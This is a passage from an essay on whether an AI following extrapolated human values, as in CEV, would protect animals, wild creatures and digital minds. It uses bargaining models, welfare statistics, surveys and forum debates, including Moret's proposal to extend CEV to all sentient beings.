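An agreement could affect beings that nobody has noticed. Biologists have described about two million species and think that several million more exist. Someone who cares about every creature that can feel would include the undiscovered ones, but someone who cares only about dogs, whales and elephants would not.

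Factual mistakes can do as much damage as indifference. Into the 1980s, some surgeons operated on newborns with little or no anaesthetic, partly because doctors doubted that newborns felt much pain. The parents loved their babies, but most did not know anything was wrong. When researchers showed that the pain was real and dangerous, practice changed because many people cared about babies. If nobody cared about a being, similar evidence would give nobody a reason to act.

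People know that farmed fish exist, but most give them little thought. *Estimating global numbers of farmed fishes killed for food annually* (Mood, Lara and colleagues, 2023) estimates that about 124 billion were killed in 2019, compared with 80 billion birds and mammals. About 70% of the fish had no legal welfare protection at slaughter, and fewer than 1% had any protection specific to fish.

Conscious computer programs may one day join them. *What could AI mean for animals?* cites a recent survey of 166 consciousness researchers, most of whom said that machines "probably" or "definitely" could be conscious. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2023 survey of American adults, one in five of whom believed that some AI systems were already sentient, meaning able to feel. If an AI were sentient, 38% would support legal rights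 for it, but 69% would support a ban on creating such systems. A ban would protect digital minds by preventing their creation. If somebody made them anyway, they would depend on the people who favoured rights. Answering a survey requires no sacrifice, so the results tell us little about what those people would give up.

### Whether some human will surely care

In an online discussion of CEV, Julian Bradshaw wrote that its one serious problem is that only humans are a source of values. The AI would consider animals, aliens and other AIs to the extent that humans cared about them, which did not seem "quite just" to him. Oliver Habryka, who runs an internet forum about AI and rationality, answered that people who object in this way are confusing morality with game theory. He argued that humans contribute their wishes because they control what future AI systems will care about and have to coordinate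 with one another to build one, while they don't need to coordinate with animals. He added that at least one of the humans taking part will very likely think that animals matter, so animals will get a share of the future if the people who control it want them to.

Habryka's prediction very likely holds for any animal that people know well. Even farmed shrimps have a charity, the Shrimp Welfare Project, which provides equipment to stun them before slaughter. But one person's care doesn't secure much. If one bargainer in 1,000 has a care parameter of 0.1 and the rest have 0, the voiceless party's share is 0.1/1,000, or 0.0001.

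A ten-thousandth could still be a lot. In Forethought's example, ten billion people have $100 trillion, and 0.0001 of that is $10 billion. That is only about 8 cents for each fish that farmers killed in 2019, but if people settled a galaxy of 100 billion stars, the same share would be ten million stars. That would be enough to provide lavishly for every hen now alive, and the other bargainers would hardly miss it.

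Whether anybody cares also depends on how many people take part. Another participant in the discussion thought it much more likely that a few powerful people would negotiate over the AI than that everyone alive would count equally. Suppose again that one person in 1,000 has a care parameter of 0.1 for some obscure creature. If everyone in the world bargains, millions of them care, and the creature gets 0.0001. If six people chosen at random bargain, there is a 99.4% chance that none of them cares and the creature gets nothing. Otherwise, almost certainly only one of them cares, and the creature gets about 0.017. The average is the same 0.0001. Real negotiators aren't a random sample, however, and any interest they have in shrimps is more likely to be commercial than altruistic.

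### Paying for sanctuaries and stopping harm

A bargainer who cares about hens can use their share of resources to pay for a sanctuary, but that doesn't stop other bargainers from keeping hens in cages. To stop them, the bargainer has to get them to agree to give up something they want.

Suppose ten bargainers divide one unit, and each unit is worth the same to everyone. Nine of them would each gain 0.05 from keeping hens in cages, and the tenth, A, would give up at most 0.3 to prevent it. Because they can compensate one another, under the Nash solution they choose the practice that maximizes their total utility and divide the gains equally. Cages give the nine a total of 9 × 0.05 = 0.45, and A loses only 0.3, so the bargainers choose cages.

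Requiring A's consent protects only A. Suppose nobody can use cages unless everyone agrees. Total utility with cages is 1 + 0.45 − 0.3 = 1.15, so each bargainer ends up with 0.115. To reach that level, A has to receive 0.415 of the unit, and the others get 0.065 each. A accepts because she would have only 0.1 if she refused. The bargainers compensate her generously for what happens to the hens, who get nothing.

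If the cages already exist and would remain if the talks failed, A doesn't even get compensation. Without a deal, the nine would each have 0.05 and A would have −0.3. Under the agreement, the cages stay and each of the ten gains 0.1, an equal share of the unit.

The result depends on how much people would give up, so it would be the same if the hens' suffering doubled while the amount A would give up stayed at 0.3. Being outnumbered also greatly weakens her position. With 1,000 bargainers, one person who would give up her entire share to end a practice will fail if the other 999 would each give up a little more than a thousandth of theirs to keep it.

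The hens in this example could be spared cages in two ways. If two of the ten bargainers would each give up 0.3 to prevent cages, their combined 0.6 would outweigh the 0.4 that the other eight would gain, so slight care can prevail when enough people share it. Cages could also become less valuable. If a good substitute for eggs reduced each of the nine's gains from 0.05 to 0.03, cages would be worth only 0.27 to them, and A's 0.3 would be enough to prevent them. According to the Arbital argument about animals in a very rich world, we should expect something like this.

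CEV might not treat the cages as a matter for compromise. On Arbital, Yudkowsky explains that if people agree that they don't want a runaway AI to eat them but disagree about pizza toppings, an AI following CEV should protect them from the runaway AI and leave the toppings alone. Eating meat could fall into either category. People who oppose it think that, at least for the pig, it resembles being eaten by a runaway AI, but many others see it as a choice of topping.

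Dickens raises the same difficulty in *Which types of AI alignment research are most likely to be…*, which reviews twelve kinds of research into making AI systems do what people want. An AI that follows human preferences in general will take into account the preferences of people who care about animals and digital minds. Dickens is unsure what happens when these preferences conflict with other people's wishes "to eat meat, experience nature, or have robot slaves".

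### Care for nature without care for its animals

Of these wishes, only the wish to experience nature is a kind of care. Someone who loves wild places may devote much of her share to them, and the animals there will benefit or suffer according to what she values. In the model, her care parameter could be 0.1 for wilderness and 0 for the deer in it.

At Oostvaardersplassen, a Dutch nature reserve, the managers let herds of deer, cattle and horses live with as little interference as possible. In the hard winter of 2017–18, more than half of the roughly 5,200 animals died. Rangers shot most of those that died because they were starving. Protesters threw hay over the fences. Both the managers and the protesters cared about the reserve, but the managers wanted a natural landscape, while the protesters wanted the animals fed.

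Most animals in the wild die young. A female cod may lay millions of eggs in a season, and in a stable population only about two of all her offspring survive to breed. The others starve or get eaten, usually within days. Nobody knows whether fish that small suffer, but if they do, a person who loves nature and pays to fill a planet with living oceans is creating suffering on an enormous scale. In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, Moret warns that a civilization with a superintelligent AI might do this deliberately, by spreading life or remaking other planets, or accidentally, by carrying life on spaceships it failed to clean.

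Habryka's argument that some human will surely care therefore works in both directions. *Animal welfare concerns are dominated by post-ASI futures* asks how confident we can be that no living person would, even after extrapolation, want to keep parts of the Earth in their "natural" state, or to spend the life of the universe on a real farm with live, unmodified animals. Among eight billion people, somebody surely would. If one person in 1,000 has a care parameter of 0.1 for wild nature, it gets a weight of 0.0001, the same as hens get from the same number of people who care about them. These people want real nature or real farms, so a substitute can't satisfy them as it could people who only want eggs.

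### Pets, pigs and chickens

Animals show how far human care alone can protect a party, because the law gives them almost nothing else to rely on. Americans spend about $150 billion a year on their pets, according to the pet industry's trade association, and every state treats at least some animal cruelty as a felony. But most states exempt customary farming practices from their cruelty laws, so a farmer can routinely castrate piglets without anaesthetic, though he would probably be prosecuted for doing the same to puppies.

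American slaughterhouses kill roughly ten billion land animals a year, and well over 95% of them are chickens and other poultry. The federal law that requires slaughterhouses to stun animals before killing them doesn't cover poultry. The main federal law on animal care, the Animal Welfare Act, excludes animals raised for food and the rats and mice that breeders supply to laboratories.

A pet does well because one household loves it and spends its own share on it, while the law requires almost nothing of anyone else. Pets without such a household fare much worse. The ASPCA, an American animal charity, estimates that shelters put down about 600,000 dogs and cats in 2024. Chickens need restraint from the large majority of people who eat them, and A could not buy that kind of protection for the hens.

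Many people say they care about animals. In a 2015 Gallup poll, 32% of Americans agreed that animals deserve the same rights as people to be free from harm and exploitation, up from 25% in 2008. In Gallup's polls of the same decade, about 5% called themselves vegetarian. In 2022, 63% of Swiss voters rejected a proposal to abolish factory farming over 25 years. This was a harder test than the vote on California's cages, because the Swiss proposal would have covered imports and every kind of farm animal.

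*What could AI mean for animals?* points out that the world could already afford to end factory farming many times over and chooses not to. The amount of meat produced per person has nearly doubled since 1961, as people in many countries became able to afford it. So growing richer can increase demand for a harmful practice long before it increases what people will give up to end it. This doesn't refute the example of the person who kept 9 units and gave away 41, since most people are still far from satisfying their own wants.

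### Whether reflection widens care

How people vote and eat today may be a poor guide to what they would want after extrapolation, and Yudkowsky expects most of them to change their minds if animals do matter. There is some evidence that thinking about the question changes minds. In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) assigned 1,332 university students to read about and discuss either the ethics of eating meat or the ethics of giving to charity. Afterwards, 43% of the first group thought eating meat from factory farms was unethical, compared with 29% of the second. Campus restaurant receipts showed that the share of the first group's larger purchases containing meat fell from 52% to 45%, while the second group's stayed at 52%.

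These students had read one philosophy article and discussed it for 50 minutes, so a 14-point difference is impressive, although most still did not condemn factory farming. Professors of ethics have thought about such matters for much longer. *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (Schwitzgebel and Rust, 2014) reports a survey in which 60% of them considered it bad to regularly eat the meat of mammals, compared with 19% of professors outside philosophy. The ethicists were about as likely as other professors to have eaten such meat at their last evening meal. For CEV, their opinions may matter more than their behavior, because the AI would act on what people wish they wanted. But people who go into ethics may already differ from others, and 40% of the ethicists did not object to eating meat regularly.

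Growing up seems to have the opposite effect. In *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do* (2021), Wilks, Caviola and colleagues asked adults and children aged five to nine whom they would save in an emergency. Many of the children valued a dog's life as much as a person's, and most would save ten pigs rather than one human. Almost all the adults would save one human rather than a hundred dogs or pigs. The researchers think people probably learn from their society to rank humans so far above animals. If so, the result of extrapolation depends on whether the AI treats this ranking as knowledge the children lacked or as a prejudice the adults picked up.

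People who think hard about nature also reach opposite conclusions. Some decide that reducing suffering matters most, and others that spreading life as widely as possible does. *Animal welfare concerns are dominated by post-ASI futures* suggests that extrapolation may have no obvious or privileged endpoint. If small differences in the extrapolation procedure lead to very different wishes, its designers will partly decide how much humanity cares about animals, whether they mean to or not.

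Dickens (2026), in *I used to think aligned ASI would be good for all sentient beings*, lost confidence for a different reason. ASI is artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. Ten years earlier, Dickens had expected researchers to build something like CEV and had felt fairly sure that humanity's extrapolated values would include every sentient being. Companies instead train their systems on people's ratings and on written lists of virtues. Dickens expects that if an AI raised animal welfare unprompted when a user asked for meal ideas, users would dislike it and the company would train the habit out. He gives a deep solution such as CEV an 80% chance of being good for animals, and today's methods a 50% chance if they work. His overall estimate is about 70% for a future in which people keep control of AI. These are guesses, and Dickens says he isn't an alignment researcher,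 but they show how much the optimistic view depends on a kind of AI that nobody is currently building.

Others disagree widely on the question. In March 2026, *AGI & Animals* (Tremlett, 2026) asked readers of a forum for effective altruists, people who try to work out how to do the most good, whether artificial general intelligence that goes well for humans will go well for animals. According to one reader of the final vote, a slight majority disagreed, with clusters at "mostly disagree" and "slightly agree". Erich Grunewald argued that meat can't get much cheaper or tastier but its substitutes can, so technology should eventually make it easy to act on kinder values. Peter Wildeford worried that an AI might just imitate the human values of 2025. Several people thought the answer depended on wild animals, because there are so many more of them and humans could take them to other planets.

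The comments on *AI probably won't make factory farms obsolete* are similarly divided. One commenter noticed that effective altruists who don't focus on animals are nearly certain that AI will end factory farming, while most of those who do are not. Those who work on animals may be too influenced by present-day politics, such as the farm lobby's campaigns to ban meat grown from cells. *The future will be weirder than that* objects that we have no reason to expect the politics of 2026 to matter after such a large change. That is a good reason to doubt the pessimists' forecasts, but it doesn't tell us what will replace those politics. And the end of factory farming would not help wild animals or digital minds.

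### Extrapolating the wishes of every sentient being

If human care is so unreliable, the AI could take the wishes of other beings into account directly. Under Moret's proposal, Sentientist Coherent Extrapolated Volition, the AI would fulfil what all sentient beings would agree they want if they could think about it for much longer and in better circumstances. In effect, every sentient being would become a bargainer, including animals, possible digital minds and beings that don't exist yet.

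Moret compares ordinary CEV with two plans that nobody would accept. One would extrapolate only the wishes of the chief executive of the company that builds the AI, and the other only the wishes of men. After enough reflection, the executive might want everyone's interests to count as much as his own. We would still reject the plan, because he might not, and everyone else would then suffer the consequences. Moret thinks animals are in the same position under ordinary CEV but at greater risk, because people generally care more about other people than about animals, and already inflict immense suffering on animals for the small benefit of taste. If men had treated women as humans treat factory-farmed animals, we would have even less reason to trust men's extrapolated wishes.

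The harm could also be larger. Digital minds might cost very little to copy, so people could easily create huge numbers that suffer, perhaps in scientific simulations and perhaps without knowing that they suffer. Wild animals breed without anyone's help. Keeping a large human population in misery would require stopping people from rebelling, refusing to have children or killing themselves. Moret concludes that even a small chance of suffering on this scale is a very strong reason to prefer his version.

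The AI would build a detailed model of each animal's mind and work out how its wishes would change with more knowledge and time, without altering the animal itself. It would do this for any being with a non-negligible chance of sentience. We have no idea what a squirrel would want after this extrapolation, but Moret doesn't think this matters much, since we can't say what our own extrapolated wishes would be either.

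Moret proposes that the AI serve those who exist at the time and add new beings as they appear. He rejects the simplest rule, which would have the AI satisfy everyone who will exist after it acts, because the AI could then create vast numbers of digital minds with wishes that are easy to grant and ignore everyone else. Under his rule, if humans persuaded the AI to fill a planet with wild animals, the animals' wish not to suffer would count once they existed, and Moret expects the AI to act on it almost at once.

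This rule narrows the zero-care gap but doesn't close it completely. When the AI decides whether to create a group of beings, they don't exist yet, so they still depend on other people's care. A simulated mind that runs for a few seconds might suffer and end before its wishes have any effect.

Critics have worried most about what the new participants would want. One asked whether a CEV that was half human and half spider would be better than a wholly human one, given how spiders feed. Moret answers that the spiders' victims would also take part, and that no wish is stronger than the wish to be free from unbearable suffering. That answer works when the victims are numerous and the predators' wishes are weaker. It is less reassuring if, as another critic imagines, a huge alien civilization takes part and each of its members feels a mild distaste for humans. If the procedure adds up wishes,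 enough mild distaste could outweigh our desire to live. Moret acknowledges that it's unclear whether the AI could always find an outcome acceptable to everyone, but says ordinary CEV faces such conflicts too.

Even without hostility, the number of animals is a problem. The world has an estimated 20 quadrillion ants, about two and a half million for every human. If each ant's factor in the Nash product had the same weight as a person's, humans together would have less than a millionth of the total weight. Giving an ant a thousandth of a human's weight, to allow for doubt about whether it feels anything and how much, would still leave ants with about 2,500 times as much weight as humanity. The weights would have to be far smaller than that, and somebody would have to choose them. *CEV*, a utilitarian critique, calls the choice of whose minds to include "totally arbitrary" and challenges the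 exclusion of dead humans and beings that want to maximize suffering. Sentience is a less arbitrary boundary than species, because only a being that can feel can suffer, but the weights given to the beings included would matter far more than the boundary itself.

Bradshaw wanted to include fewer beings than Moret did. He would include those who think much as humans do, but he rejected the half-spider CEV. To explain why human care wasn't enough, he imagined a society in which only a quarter of the thinking, feeling members were human. He thought it would plainly be wrong for the AI in charge to treat the other three quarters as a secondary concern. Humanity's extrapolated wishes might correct this by giving them a place of their own, but he saw no guarantee that this would happen.

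Habryka answered that how to treat animals is an important and difficult question, so it makes sense to leave it until people are much wiser rather than settle it irreversibly now. Bradshaw replied that it might then be too late, because whoever the AI listens to at the start will decide whether anyone else can join. Both worry about an irreversible mistake. Including spiders might be impossible to undo if their wishes then counted in the decision, and so might excluding conscious programs if humans liked having them as servants. A provisional arrangement could reduce both risks, for example by forbidding severe suffering while leaving the question of who takes part open for review.

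Some participants defended the human boundary as a Schelling point, as Yudkowsky does. They argued that if vegans may add animals, others will want to add God, the trees or their ancestors, and the negotiations will collapse, to the benefit of whoever is strongest. This is a serious practical argument, though it would have supported narrower boundaries in the past just as well. Moret asks us to imagine that, many years ago, people had chosen whose wishes to extrapolate according to what then seemed socially acceptable. They would have left out many powerless humans, and we would wish that they had considered the moral reasons instead.

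Moret doesn't conclude that anyone should try to build the sentientist version. An AI designed to value digital minds might create a great many of them and, through some flaw, fail to detect their suffering. An AI that took no interest in them would be less likely to create so many. An error that reversed the AI's goal would also be worse the more beings the goal covered. And if some of the people in charge strongly preferred ordinary CEV, insisting on the wider version could provoke a backlash that left animals worse off. Those people would have to consent to the change, so animals could be included in their own right only if enough of the humans with power already cared about them, or if those who cared had something to offer the rest.
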